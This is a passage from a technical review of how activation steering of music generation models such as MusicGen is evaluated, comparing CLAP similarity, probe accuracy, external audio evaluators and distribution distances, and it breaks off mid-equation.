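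The two papers report noticeably different correlations for CLAP on the same dataset. The choice of checkpoint explains part of the difference, since correlations for the five checkpoints that Kuan and colleagues tested range from 0.351 to 0.432. Takano and colleagues also removed listeners who gave high ratings to deliberately mismatched pairs, which may have changed the averages. An average of four ratings is imprecise, so even a perfect metric would not reach a correlation of 1.

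An average over 250 clips is more reliable than the correlation of 0.28 for single clips suggests, because random errors partly cancel. But adding more clips does not help if the score does not change with a whole class of changes in the audio, such as swapped roles.

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *CAF-Score*, keep CLAP and add an audio-language model's rating to it:

CAF = 0.8 × CLAP + 0.2 × rating

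The CLAP term is the highest score of any window in the clip. The rating is the average of the scores the language model might give, weighted by their probabilities, which avoids many of the ties that occur when the model outputs a single number. On BRACE, a benchmark of human preferences between captions, the best combination of CLAP term and rating agreed with people on 73.1% of pairs, compared with 69.6% for the best CLAP model alone. Lee and colleagues report that the combination also usually agreed with listeners better than CLAP did on RELATE. For steering, the highest-scoring window is a poor choice because a clip that followed the prompt for ten seconds and then drifted away could keep its full score.

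An audio-language model's accuracy can also overstate how much it uses the audio. In Cheng and Lerch's swap test, Qwen2-Audio chose the correct caption 68.1% of the time, but it reached 64.4% without any audio by picking the more plausible caption. On the mixes that differed only in which instrument entered first, its accuracy was 53.7%.

That shortcut matters less when steered and unsteered clips have the same prompt, because the plausibility of the text is then the same for both. The closest existing test is CompA, a benchmark of everyday sounds in which a model has to find the right clip for a given caption. When the clips differed in the order of events, AQAScore succeeded on 52% of items and ordinary CLAP checkpoints on 4.5% to 9.25%. AQAScore therefore looks promising for comparing clips under a fixed prompt. It still needs testing on music, as do the other two metrics. Kuan and colleagues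 leave that test of AQAScore to future work.

### What a large drop shows

Despite these weaknesses, CLAP similarity falls when steering is heavy. It dropped from 0.332 to 0.155 when Zhao and colleagues steered every layer at every step, and to 0.133 when they combined strong steering toward notes with a second attribute. When they steered toward musical keys with directions learned from real recordings, the similarity fell from 0.315 at the weakest setting to 0.247 at the strongest.

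Cheng and Lerch's distances help explain why CLAP detects such large changes but not swaps. The median distance from a caption to the captions of other recordings was 0.37 to 0.71, more than ten times the distance to its swapped version. CLAP separates descriptions of different music well, so the score should drop a lot when music no longer resembles its description.

A large drop in CLAP similarity is good evidence that the match between the output and the prompt has changed, but it does not identify the cause. The music may have lost the instruments or style in the prompt, or artefacts may have made the sound unlike anything in CLAP's training data. Some of the drop may be intended. If the prompt asks for a slow song and the user steers toward a faster tempo, successful steering should make the output fit the prompt less well.

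### Reading a value such as 0.33

A score of 0.33 corresponds to an angle of about 71 degrees between the two embeddings, but it is hard to tell from this alone whether the match is good. To interpret the score, a reader needs to know what the same checkpoint gives for music unrelated to the text. A researcher can measure this by scoring each unsteered clip against the prompt of a different clip, which requires no new audio.

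Suppose these mismatched pairs average 0.10. Unsteered clips score 0.332 with their own prompts, which is 0.232 higher. The drop of 0.029 in MusicRFM's strongest single-note setting is one eighth of that difference. Every clip might follow its prompt slightly less closely, or one clip in eight might no longer match its prompt at all while the rest are unaffected. If mismatched pairs averaged 0.15 instead, the same drop could mean that about one clip in six no longer matches its prompt, and the score of 0.155 under the heaviest steering would be almost as low as for unrelated music.

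Subtracting each unsteered clip's score from the score of the steered clip with the same prompt would show how the drop is distributed across clips. It would also remove the variation due to some prompts scoring higher than others, making small average differences easier to detect.

In a further check that is closer to CLAP's training task, the researcher ranks all 250 prompts by similarity to each steered clip and records how often the clip's own prompt comes first. Guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time, and the unsteered clips provide the success rate without steering. Because this measure compares scores for the same clip, it does not change if steering raises or lowers the clip's similarity to every text equally. It would still miss a swap of roles between two instruments unless another prompt described the swapped version, and even then the order of those two prompts would probably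 be close to a guess.

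## Probe accuracy as a measure of control

When Zhao and colleagues steer toward notes at η0 = 0.60, the probe assigns 82.4% of the clips to the intended note. We can read this as the share of clips in which a listener would hear that note only if the probe works on generated music and steering did not raise the probe's score without changing the sound.

### The scoring probe and the steering probes

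MusicRFM uses two sets of probes. The binary probes supply the steering directions, and each separates one note from the rest. The scoring probes are multiclass, with one output per note. Training pushes the output for the correct note toward 1 and the other eleven toward 0. A softmax turns the outputs into probabilities, and the prediction is the note with the highest probability.

The two sets are otherwise almost the same. Both use the RFM procedure on time-averaged activations from the layers of MusicGen-large, with SynTheory as training data. Zhao and colleagues train on 70% of the clips, choose settings on 15% and test on the remaining 15%. They try 100 random settings for each layer's probe and 300 for an aggregation model that combines the layers.

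The table below compares the scoring probes' accuracy on held-out synthetic clips with their accuracy on steered music. It also includes the simple linear probes that Zhao and colleagues trained for comparison.

| Category | Chance | Linear probe, synthetic clips | RFM probe, synthetic clips | RFM probe, music steered at η0 = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chords | 0.250 | 0.834 | 0.984 | 0.344 |
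| Intervals | 0.083 | 0.618 | 0.975 | 0.223 |
| Scales | 0.143 | 0.158 | 0.956 | 0.176 |
| Chord progressions | 0.053 | 0.725 | 0.943 | 0.114 |
| Time signatures | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.900 | 0.245 |
| Notes | 0.083 | 0.761 | 0.850 | 0.824 |

Notes have the lowest RFM accuracy on SynTheory's synthetic clips but by far the highest on steered music. A probe's test score on SynTheory is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy after steering.

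### From synthetic chords to whole songs

The fall from 0.984 to 0.344 for chords has two possible causes. Steering may rarely produce the intended chord quality, or the probe may fail to recognise it in a full arrangement. Suppose that a share s of the clips has the intended quality, that the probe recognises it with probability r, and that the probe is right a quarter of the time on the other clips. Then

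accuracy = s · r + (1 − s) / 4

On its own, a probe accuracy of 0.344 is consistent with steering having succeeded in anywhere from 13% to 100% of clips. The lower figure assumes that the probe works as well on songs as on synthetic clips (r = 0.984), while the higher one (s = 1) assumes that it recognises successful steering 34.4% of the time.

The probe is likely to do worse on songs. A SynTheory chord clip repeats a single triad, whereas a song in C major usually moves between major and minor triads. Averaging the activations over the song mixes the signals from both kinds of chord, but the softmax still gives one class the highest probability. The right answer is also unclear for a song that follows the instruction "major" but includes some minor chords.

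Zhao and colleagues accept much of this. They told a reviewer that samples seemed to follow the controls even where probe accuracy was low, and attributed this partly to the mismatch between SynTheory and generated music. In the paper, they advise treating probe accuracies as relative indicators of the trend as η0 rises, not as absolute levels.

For scales, though, the problem is probably the steering. The linear probe, which can use only one fixed direction per class, scores 0.158 on synthetic scales, barely above chance, while the RFM probe scores 0.956. MusicGen's activations therefore contain information about scales, but not in a form that a single direction captures. MusicRFM steers by adding a single direction, so it is unlikely to work well for scales.

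The evidence on chords is less consistent. *Exploring the Internal Mechanisms of Music LLMs*, a study of single chords, found that MusicGen has difficulty forming linearly separable representations of chord quality. That would also make chords hard to steer with one vector. But the linear probe in the table scores higher on chords (0.834) than on notes (0.761), and notes are easy to steer.

Probes trained on real recordings should be less affected by the change of material. Zhao and colleagues trained some on MusicBench, where accuracy on held-out recordings was 75.3% for notes and 67.5% for keys. When they steered toward keys, accuracy reached 61.9% at the strongest setting, close to the held-out figure. This is consistent with a smaller mismatch, although keys are a different attribute and may be easier to steer. Scoring the SynTheory-steered clips with the MusicBench note probe would be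 a more direct test.

### Steering along directions that the probe responds to

The other objection is that the measure is circular. Steering changes the activations that the probe reads, so the probe's score can rise even if the music hasn't changed.

Genre steering in MusicGen-small is the plainest case, because Joe and colleagues use a linear probe's own weights w, scaled to length 1, as the steering vector r. Leaving aside its constant term, the probe gives an activation h the score w · h. Steering replaces h with (h + αr)/(1 + α), so the score becomes

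(w · h + α‖w‖) / (1 + α)

Suppose ‖w‖ is 1 and a clip scores −0.2, which puts it outside the target genre. At α = 0.5 the new score is (−0.2 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.2, which puts it inside. The score would be the same even if the change had no effect on the later layers and the clip sounded exactly as before. Joe and colleagues avoided this problem by using CLAP and listeners, instead of the probe, to score their clips.

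MusicRFM's evaluation is less directly circular, since the probe that scores the output is not the one that supplied the vector. But both probes learned to recognise the same notes from the same clips and layers, so the multiclass scoring probe's C♯ output probably responds to much the same direction as the vector. Zhao and colleagues do not report how closely the directions match.

How much this matters depends on which activations the scoring probe reads, and there are two ways to obtain them:

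- **From the steered run.** The probe reads MusicGen's activations while the vector is being added. The average then contains the vector itself, including whatever earlier layers have added to the running sum, and accuracy can rise without any change in the sound.
- **From the finished audio.** The clip goes back through EnCodec and an unsteered MusicGen. The added vector is gone, so steering can affect the probe only through what it did to the audio.

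Zhao and colleagues don't specify which method they used. They refer to the "classification accuracy of generated samples", and their feature extraction starts from audio files, which suggests the second. But when they vary the strength over time, they plot probe scores against generation steps, and they could have logged those scores during the run. The evaluation script in their released code should show which it was.

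Re-encoding the audio removes the direct form of circularity, but a subtler form remains because both sets of probes could share a mistake. If they learned from the synthetic data to associate C♯ with some quality of tone, steering might produce that quality and the scoring probe would classify the result as C♯. Only a measurement that doesn't depend on MusicGen's activations can rule this out.

Some methods tie the probe even more closely to generation. *SMITIN* (Koo, Wichern and colleagues, 2024) steers a music model's attention heads along the directions of logistic-regression probes and uses probes to monitor the intervention as it runs. When a method uses a probe to decide how strongly to steer, a high score from that probe is no longer independent evidence that the steering worked.

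### The reviewers' challenge and the external evaluators

MusicRFM's reviewers questioned the reuse of probes. One said that a pretrained tool, such as an audio chord estimator, would be a better test for notes and chords. Another pointed out that the probes did very well on synthetic clips and poorly on steered ones. This reviewer concluded that either most of the control was weak or the probes were unreliable on real music, in which case the paper should report how well they correlate with human evaluation.

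Zhao and colleagues called the chord-estimator suggestion "an important factor that we overlooked" and added external evaluators, which work on the waveform, for three categories:

- **Notes.** A chromagram adds up the energy of the sound in each of the twelve pitch classes. A clip counts as correct if the target has the highest average energy.
- **Chords.** An estimator built on the audio library Essentia labels the chords through the clip. The clip counts as correct if the most frequent label matches the target.
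- **Tempo.** A detector from the library librosa finds onsets, the moments when new sounds begin, and gives a rate per second weighted by their strength.

For notes, raising η0 from 0.15 to 0.60 increases chromagram accuracy from 18.5% to 66.47% and probe accuracy from 23.1% to 82.4%. The chromagram is computed from the audio without using MusicGen's activations, so steering must be adding energy at the target pitch. This rules out the extreme version of the circularity objection, that steering raises the probe's score without changing the sound.

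A gap of 16 points between the probe and the chromagram remains at the strongest setting. The probe may count clips it shouldn't, or the chromagram may be too strict, because a clip with a prominent C♯ fails if the bass puts slightly more energy into G♯. Neither tool measures quite what a listener would. For example, a chromagram cannot distinguish a melody centred on C♯ from a C♯ drone.

The prompted clips help show how much of the gap comes from the added vector. The chromagram results in each pair of rows below are within 1.5 points of each other, but the steering strengths differ.

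| Condition | η0 | Chromagram | Probe | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0 | 36.0% | 43.6% | 7.6 |
| Steering only | 0.30 | 34.5% | 46.1% | 11.6 |
| Prompt and steering | 0.15 | 53.6% | 65.7% | 12.1 |
| Steering only | 0.45 | 52.5% | 68.4% | 15.9 |
| Prompt and steering | 0.30 | 67.8% | 82.6% | 14.8 |
| Steering only | 0.60 | 66.5% | 82.4% | 15.9 |

If the vector were inflating the probe's score, the gap should grow as steering gets stronger. It does, but only by 1 to 4 points. Most of the gap is present with a weaker vector, and about half or more of it with no vector, so it seems to come mainly from a difference between the two tools. However, if the probe reads activations during generation, the words "Note: C♯" could also affect its score, because the prompt reaches every layer through cross-attention.

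The probe's accuracy on generated music sometimes exceeds its accuracy on its own test set. With the note in the prompt and η0 at 0.60, it reaches 95.2%, compared with 85.0% on held-out synthetic notes. The wide pitch range of the synthetic notes could explain the difference. SynTheory's 9,936 note clips, divided among 12 notes and 92 instruments, cover nine octaves of each note. Some of these octaves must be so low or high that the pitch is hard to identify, and generated music probably uses them much less. The chromagram also gives its highest result in this condition, 85.1%.

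### Weaker evidence for chords and tempo

For chords, the two measures agree in level as well as trend. At η0 = 0.60, Essentia detects the target in 35.0% of clips and the probe in 34.4%. But both figures are only about ten points above chance, and similar totals don't mean that the tools detect the target in the same clips. With totals this low, the two sets of clips could in principle have no overlap. Even for notes, where the totals are 66.5% and 82.4%, the overlap could be as low as about 49% of all clips. Counting agreement clip by clip would show whether the probe and the external tool detect the same thing, and it would need no new audio.

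The chord evaluator may also be unable to recognize two of MusicRFM's four targets. Essentia's standard chord detector matches sound only to major and minor triads, but two of the targets are diminished and augmented. Unless Zhao and colleagues extended the detector, no clip steered toward those two could count as correct. The highest possible score would then be 50%, with chance still at 25%, so 35.0% would be a better result than it appears. Accuracy for each target would show whether the detector has this limit.

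The tempo probe predicts a number, so it has no classification accuracy to compare. Zhao and colleagues found that conventional tempo detectors separated "fast" from "slow" generations poorly, so they measured onset rate instead. They also told a reviewer that the tempo probe had essentially learned event density from SynTheory's simple drum patterns. Their evaluation therefore doesn't use the activations, but it measures the property that the probe happened to learn. A busier hi-hat could raise the onset rate without changing the tempo.

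| Size of η0 | Mean onset rate, steered slower (negative η0) | Mean onset rate, steered faster (positive η0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 26.24 | 30.48 |
| 0.30 | 25.07 | 30.01 |
| 0.45 | 20.97 | 30.88 |
| 0.60 | 18.66 | 31.65 |

The average onset rate rises from the strongest push toward slow to the strongest push toward fast, with one small dip. Zhao and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.283 between η0 and onset rate. They must have computed it over individual clips, because the eight averages would give 0.98. Steering clearly shifts the average, but a single clip's onset rate depends much more on other things, such as its prompt. Comparing each clip with an unsteered clip from the same prompt would remove some of that variation. Adding the tempo to the prompt in addition to steering raised the correlation to 0.433.

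Most of the change is on the slow side. Going from −0.15 to −0.60 lowers the rate by 7.6, while going from 0.15 to 0.60 raises it by 1.2.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that steering works well and that this "can be extrapolated to the other untested categories", meaning intervals, scales, chord progressions and time signatures. The three tested categories don't support this. Control was strong for notes, weak for chords and lopsided for tempo, so results for one attribute are a poor guide to another. Scales are especially doubtful because the linear probe does so badly on them. The external results make it more believable that a rise in probe accuracy reflects some change in the sound, but they don't show how large that change is for an attribute that nobody has measured from the audio.

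### External scoring in other steering studies

A method that steers generation with a probe's gradient needs an external evaluator, because it directly optimizes the probe's output, which therefore can't also be the test of success. In *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes*, Ye, Zheng and Zang (2026) steer Stable Audio Open, a model that starts from noise and removes it over 50 steps. They trained a small pitch probe on piano recordings. From 40% of the way through generation, they adjust the unfinished clip at every second step to bring the probe's output closer to a target melody.

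Ye and colleagues therefore score the audio with a separate pitch tracker, pYIN. Among frames with a detectable pitch, they measure the share whose pitch matches the target at that moment. Over 27 combinations of prompt and melody, this share rose from 0.112 without steering to 0.274 at the best setting.

To check whether steering had merely made the music easier to track, they also scored every clip against the eleven other transpositions of its target melody, which keep the rhythm and change only the pitches. Cleaner audio should raise the scores against these wrong targets too, but their average fell slightly, from 0.081 to 0.066, so the improvement was specific to the requested notes. Without steering, clips did not score significantly higher against the real target than against the wrong ones.

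pYIN follows one pitch at a time, but the generated piano music has several at once, so a correct melody note counts as a miss whenever pYIN follows another voice. This may help explain why even 0.274 seems low. Like the MusicRFM chromagram, this evaluator is more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a listener would hear the target.

A classifier that works on the output can also be external. *Composer Vector* (Jiang, Yao et al., 2025) steers models that write musical notation toward a composer's style, then runs a separately trained composer classifier on the finished scores. When the model ChatMusician was prompted for Beethoven and steered toward Bach, the classifier's average probability for Bach rose from 25.9% to 54.3%. With a Beethoven prompt, the unsteered probability for Mozart was only 6.0%, so the same probability after steering would be a larger increase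 for Mozart than for Bach.

External measures can also reveal when steering weakens the concept it was meant to strengthen. Staniszewski and colleagues score their audio models with CLAP and MuQ, encoders outside the steered models. For some concepts, such as mood in Stable Audio Open, steering layers other than those they had selected made the concept weaker. A probe on the steered layers could easily have shown an increase, because steering adds the concept vector to those layers directly.

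### Steering two attributes at once

Steering MusicGen toward two attributes at once gives higher probe accuracy for each attribute than steering toward that attribute alone, but the clips match the prompt much less well. Zhao and colleagues tested this with pairs of attributes drawn from notes, chords and intervals. For each clip, they picked a random target from each category, such as the note C and a major chord, and added both steering vectors, each at a strength of 0.3 or 0.6. They averaged the results for each attribute over the attributes it was paired with.

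| Attribute | η0 | Accuracy, steered alone | Accuracy, steered with another | CLAP, steered alone | CLAP, steered with another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.3 | 0.461 | 0.770 | 0.311 | 0.205 |
| Notes | 0.6 | 0.824 | 0.920 | 0.303 | 0.133 |
| Chords | 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.385 | 0.326 | 0.207 |
| Chords | 0.6 | 0.344 | 0.390 | 0.326 | 0.167 |
| Intervals | 0.3 | 0.156 | 0.298 | 0.324 | 0.209 |
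| Intervals | 0.6 | 0.223 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.134 |

Surprisingly, adding a second, unrelated instruction makes the first one more successful. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the combined steering weakens the prompt's influence and makes the music less varied, so the classes are easier for the probes to detect.

Probe accuracy could rise without any extra C♯ in the music. Suppose a clip counts as C♯ when its score is above zero, and steering gives the scores a mean of 0.5. If their standard deviation is 1, 69% of clips count as C♯. If less varied music reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, 84% do, although the average score is the same.

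Reduced variety alone cannot produce high accuracy. If every clip collapsed into the same sound whatever the target, the probe would assign them all to one note and be right for one target in twelve. An accuracy of 0.920 therefore requires clips that differ by target in a way the probe can distinguish, though a different drone for each of the twelve notes would be enough.

A simpler explanation is that these clips received more steering in total. Two perpendicular vectors of strength 0.3 have a combined strength of 0.42, less than a single vector at 0.6. Even allowing for the clips whose second vector was stronger, the average CLAP similarity of 0.205 is surprisingly far below the 0.303 for notes alone at 0.6. Either the two vectors interact badly or the settings were different. Zhao and colleagues do not give the gate probability for this experiment. The note results resemble those for a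 single note steered at every step, where accuracy was also above 0.9 and CLAP similarity was 0.155.

Chord and interval accuracy also hardly changed when their own steering strength doubled, rising from 0.385 to 0.390 and from 0.298 to 0.300 respectively. A stronger push toward the attribute itself therefore explains little of why these accuracies were higher than the single-attribute results. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis, which they could test by measuring the variance of the clips' embeddings. They report external evaluations only for attributes steered alone, so running the chromagram on the clips steered in combination would also show whether the target note had become more dominant.

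### Removing a concept and adding one

In *Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a probe and an external evaluator agree less well. The researchers trained linear probes on Stable Audio Open's activations to detect instruments, vocals and genres, then used the probes' coefficients as steering vectors. The presence of each concept, as measured by the probes, rose steadily with steering strength. Each vector also affected its own concept more than the others.

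They then checked the outputs with an independent audio-language model, and the results confirmed that steering could suppress a concept. The evidence that steering could add a concept was weaker. Moderate steering appeared to add the target concept only in some settings, and very strong steering could degrade the music.

A linear probe that reads the steered activations should not show this asymmetry, because adding a vector raises its score by as much as subtracting the vector lowers it. The effect on the music may still be asymmetrical, because adding a saxophone requires the model to generate a convincing saxophone part that fits the rest of the clip, while removing one leaves it free to generate almost anything else. A badly damaged clip may also count as having no saxophone.

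Steering in MusicRFM has a similar imbalance, lowering onset rates much more than it raises them. Most of MusicRFM's other targets involve adding something, such as a note or a chord quality. A rising probe score most needs to be checked against the audio for targets of this kind.

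## How the four metrics move as steering strength grows

Stronger steering should add more of the intended attribute and move the music further from the unsteered output. Zhao and colleagues measured both effects for seven categories at four strengths, and the categories differ too much for a single curve to describe steering in general. The table shows three of the categories.

| Category and metric | η0 = 0.15 | η0 = 0.30 | η0 = 0.45 | η0 = 0.60 |
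|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes: probe accuracy (chance 0.083) | 0.231 | 0.461 | 0.684 | 0.824 |
| Notes: MMD | 0.052 | 0.127 | 0.217 | 0.476 |
| Notes: FD | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.138 | 0.180 |
| Notes: CLAP similarity | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.303 |
| Time signatures: probe accuracy (chance 0.125) | 0.172 | 0.204 | 0.238 | 0.245 |
| Time signatures: MMD | 0.356 | 1.046 | 1.980 | 2.647 |
| Time signatures: FD | 0.162 | 0.264 | 0.402 | 0.492 |
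| Time signatures: CLAP similarity | 0.320 | 0.317 | 0.278 | 0.264 |
| Scales: probe accuracy (chance 0.143) | 0.154 | 0.157 | 0.161 | 0.176 |
| Scales: MMD | 0.052 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.081 |
| Scales: FD | 0.114 | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.119 |
| Scales: CLAP similarity | 0.318 | 0.328 | 0.322 | 0.324 |

### Notes, time signatures and scales

For notes, stronger steering increases control steeply and changes the music fairly little. The odds that a clip counts as the intended note (the share that do divided by the share that don't) rise from 0.09 at chance to 0.30, 0.86, 2.2 and 4.7, growing by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3 with each extra 0.15 of strength. CLAP similarity has no steady trend until the last step, where it falls to 0.303.

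For time signatures, stronger steering changes the music a great deal but barely improves control. MMD grows more than sevenfold, while accuracy rises by 7.3 percentage points. The last increase in steering strength, from 0.45 to 0.60, adds 0.667 to MMD and 0.7 points to accuracy. With 250 clips for each of eight time signatures, that accuracy gain is about half its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

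If most of the change is a side effect common to all the time signatures, it could come from the metronome-like percussion in SynTheory's clips, which the steering directions may encode along with the metre. Running an instrument classifier on the steered clips could test this.

Steering at that strength does not always produce such a large distance. When Zhao and colleagues also named the time signature in the prompt, MMD at η0 = 0.60 was only 0.790 and accuracy was slightly higher, at 0.267. It is unclear why the distance was so much smaller at the same strength, but the prompted runs may again have used different settings.

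For scales, accuracy ends only 3.3 points above chance, and the two distances and CLAP similarity barely change. These flat results are weak evidence of preservation because steering toward scales probably does very little, as the linear probe results suggested.

The other categories fall between these cases. For intervals, accuracy rises from 0.121 to 0.223 and MMD from 0.078 to 0.817. For chord progressions, accuracy rises from 0.070 to 0.114 and MMD from 0.157 to 0.650. Tempo has no accuracy score, but its MMD rises from 0.112 to 1.880 and its CLAP similarity falls from 0.328 to 0.280. At η0 = 0.60, MMD ranges from 0.081 to 2.647 across attributes, although every steering vector has length 1.

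### Why the chord distances go up and down

Chords are the odd case. As η0 rises, their MMD goes from 0.063 to 0.086, 0.040 and 0.095, while accuracy climbs from 0.271 to 0.288, 0.320 and 0.344. Taken literally, the MMD values would mean that the music moved away from the unsteered output, came halfway back, and moved away again.

Sampling noise is a much more likely explanation, since it alone could produce the zigzag. If Zhao and colleagues used CMMD's settings, as their citation suggests, MMD is ten times the squared distance between the average steered and unsteered embeddings. The four values then correspond to distances of 0.079, 0.093, 0.063 and 0.097, which change by 0.01 to 0.03 from one strength to the next. Each embedding has length 1, so the average of 1,000 independent embeddings has a typical error of up to 0.032, and the average of 250 has a typical error of up to 0.063.

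FD for chords dips at the same strength, to 0.110, but this is only weak confirmation because FD and MMD are computed from the same clips. MMD for scales also goes up, down and up again. Noise alone would produce that pattern about one time in five, so the match between chords and scales could easily be chance.

The 7.3-point rise in chord accuracy is harder to attribute to chance, since it is about 3.5 standard errors with 1,000 clips per strength. Steering toward chords apparently has an effect that the probe detects but that is too small to stand out in either distance at this sample size. The steering may not degrade the audio at all, or it may degrade it too little for the distances to detect.

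### What each unit of distance buys

For notes, the table divides the gain in accuracy at each step by the MMD added in that step. This ratio roughly measures the control gained per unit of added MMD. The lower rows come from the clips that also had the note in the prompt. They include a measured value at zero strength, which the results for steering alone lack.

| Condition | Step in η0 | Accuracy gained | MMD added | Gain per unit of MMD |
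|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.230 | 0.075 | 3.1 |
| Steering only | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.223 | 0.090 | 2.5 |
| Steering only | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.140 | 0.259 | 0.54 |
| Prompt and steering | 0 to 0.15 | 0.221 | 0.024 | 9.2 |
| Prompt and steering | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.169 | 0.041 | 4.1 |
| Prompt and steering | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.095 | 0.084 | 1.1 |
| Prompt and steering | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.031 | 0.150 | 0.21 |

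The return falls at every step in both conditions. Some of the MMD increments are small enough for noise to matter, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. But the drop at the last steering-only step would remain even if every increment were off by 0.05 in the least favourable direction. The return would then be at most 0.67 at that step and at least 1.6 at each earlier one.

Part of the fall in the return occurs because MMD behaves like a squared distance. If the average embedding moves in proportion to η0, MMD grows with the square of η0, and the three steps from 0.15 to 0.60 add to it in the ratio 3 : 5 : 7. The return would then fall even if each step raised accuracy by the same amount. Using the square root of MMD removes this effect. The returns for steering alone become 1.8, 2.0 and 0.6, so steering is about equally efficient up to η0 = 0.45 and clearly less efficient after that.

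With the note in the prompt, steering at η0 = 0.30 gives an accuracy of 0.826, practically the same as steering alone at η0 = 0.60. MMD is also nearly the same (0.479 against 0.476), but FD is lower (0.119 against 0.180).

The ratio of accuracy gain to change in MMD is meaningless when MMD hardly changes. Over the full range of steering strengths, the ratio is 2.3 for chords and 1.4 for notes. The chord ratio is high only because its denominator, 0.032, is mostly noise, so it doesn't show that chords offer a better tradeoff between accuracy and MMD.

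### Checking the headline claim

For notes, the abstract reports that accuracy rises from 0.23 to 0.82 while CLAP similarity stays within about 0.02 of the unsteered baseline, but these two comparisons use different starting points.

The probe accuracy of 0.23 is for η0 = 0.15, the weakest steering. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the probe finds the target in unsteered clips, but the rate should be near the chance level of 0.083. From that baseline, steering raises accuracy by about 74 percentage points rather than 59, so the abstract understates how much the method improves control.

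At the steering strength that gives the headline probe accuracy of 0.82, CLAP similarity falls by 0.029 from the unsteered model's 0.332. The reported drop of 0.02 instead fits the weaker settings, where the drops are 0.017, 0.021 and 0.014, and also matches the average over all four settings.

The missing 0.009 is small and may not be due to steering. CLAP similarity averages 0.323 over the eight results for chords and scales, where steering changes little, so the unsteered clips may have scored a little high by chance. If scores for single clips have a standard deviation of about 0.1, an average over 250 of them has a standard error of 0.006. Measured against 0.323, the drop for notes would be 0.02 after all. The mismatched starting point for accuracy affects the interpretation of the result more.

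### Where control stops growing

Zhao and colleagues show where accuracy levels off in a separate experiment that varies the gate probability p from 0.15 to 1, where steering applies at every step. The steering-only results for single SynTheory attributes don't go far enough to show this. They don't name the attribute or the strength used in the experiment. The attribute is probably notes, since no other category came near these accuracies. The experiment apparently used no layer weights, since its results at p = 1 are identical to those for steering all layers equally.

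| p | Probe accuracy | MMD | CLAP similarity | Accuracy gained per unit of MMD, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.348 | 0.163 | 0.348 | |
| 0.30 | 0.697 | 0.272 | 0.306 | 3.2 |
| 0.45 | 0.884 | 0.769 | 0.287 | 0.38 |
| 0.60 | 0.931 | 1.343 | 0.265 | 0.082 |
| 0.75 | 0.961 | 2.145 | 0.207 | 0.037 |
| 0.90 | 0.962 | 2.853 | 0.172 | 0.001 |
| 1.00 | 0.964 | 3.440 | 0.155 | 0.003 |

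Raising p from 0.45 to 1 more than doubles the number of steered steps. Probe accuracy rises from 0.884 to 0.964, while MMD rises from 0.769 to 3.44 and CLAP similarity falls from 0.287 to 0.155.

Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so it has to flatten eventually even if control keeps growing. The odds, which have no upper limit, rise from 7.6 at p = 0.45 to 25 at p = 0.75, then stay between 25 and 27. Control as the probe measures it has therefore stopped growing by p = 0.75, at least within the precision of the experiment.

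Extra steering changes the output about as much at the end of the range as it did near the beginning, but no longer makes the target note easier to detect. From p = 0.30 onward, MMD divided by p² stays between 3.0 and 3.8, as we'd expect if each additional steered step shifted the average embedding by about the same amount.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments with time schedules suggest that average steering strength does not fully determine how much FD and CLAP similarity worsen. One schedule raised the strength steadily from zero over the clip, and another lowered it steadily to zero, so both applied the same total. The falling schedule did better on both metrics, with an FD of 0.321 and a CLAP similarity of 0.257, compared with 0.358 and 0.227 for the rising one. Perhaps music that starts under strong steering can drift back toward the prompt as the steering fades, although the differences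 are modest and could have other causes.

### Keys learned from real recordings

All of these directions came from synthetic clips. For musical keys, Zhao and colleagues steered with directions from the MusicBench probes, which were trained on real recordings.

| η0 | Probe accuracy | CLAP similarity | MMD | FD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.148 | 0.315 | 0.478 | 0.424 |
| 0.30 | 0.264 | 0.308 | 0.908 | 0.495 |
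| 0.45 | 0.479 | 0.276 | 1.563 | 0.576 |
| 0.60 | 0.619 | 0.247 | 2.615 | 0.717 |

Steering toward keys works, but it achieves much lower accuracy than steering toward notes at a similar MMD. The weakest setting for keys and the strongest for notes have nearly the same MMD, 0.478 and 0.476, yet accuracy is 0.148 for keys and 0.824 for notes. The two accuracies have different chance levels, and chance for keys is about 0.042 if the probe distinguishes all 24 major and minor keys.

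A change of key affects most of the notes in a piece, so some of the extra distance is probably necessary. The directions may also encode more than the key. Unlike SynTheory's clips, real recordings in E major might differ from recordings in E♭ major in other ways, such as having more guitars and fewer horns. Steering toward E major would then also add guitars. The drop in CLAP similarity to 0.247 fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

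For keys, the accuracy gained per unit of MMD is 0.27 as steering strength rises from 0.15 to 0.30, then 0.33 and 0.13 over the next two steps. This gain peaks at the middle step, whereas for notes it falls from the start. An S-shaped accuracy curve would explain both patterns, with the note results starting where the curve is already steep and the key results starting near its flat lower end.

### Why small pushes are cheap

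*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives an S-shaped curve of this kind for a simplified language model, which assigns each context a vector and turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. The derivation assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly, and that the steering vector is the difference between average activations with and without the concept.

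In this model, the total probability of the target concept's tokens is

p(α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x(α)))

where α is the steering strength and x, the logarithm of the odds, rises with α. The probability grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 1. If x rises in a straight line, equal steps in strength multiply the odds by a constant factor. MusicRFM's results for notes with the note in the prompt come remarkably close to this. Successive steps of 0.15 multiply the odds by 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 1.7.

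The cost follows another rule. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure it by cross-entropy, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Near zero strength, the increase is

ΔCE ≈ ½ V α²

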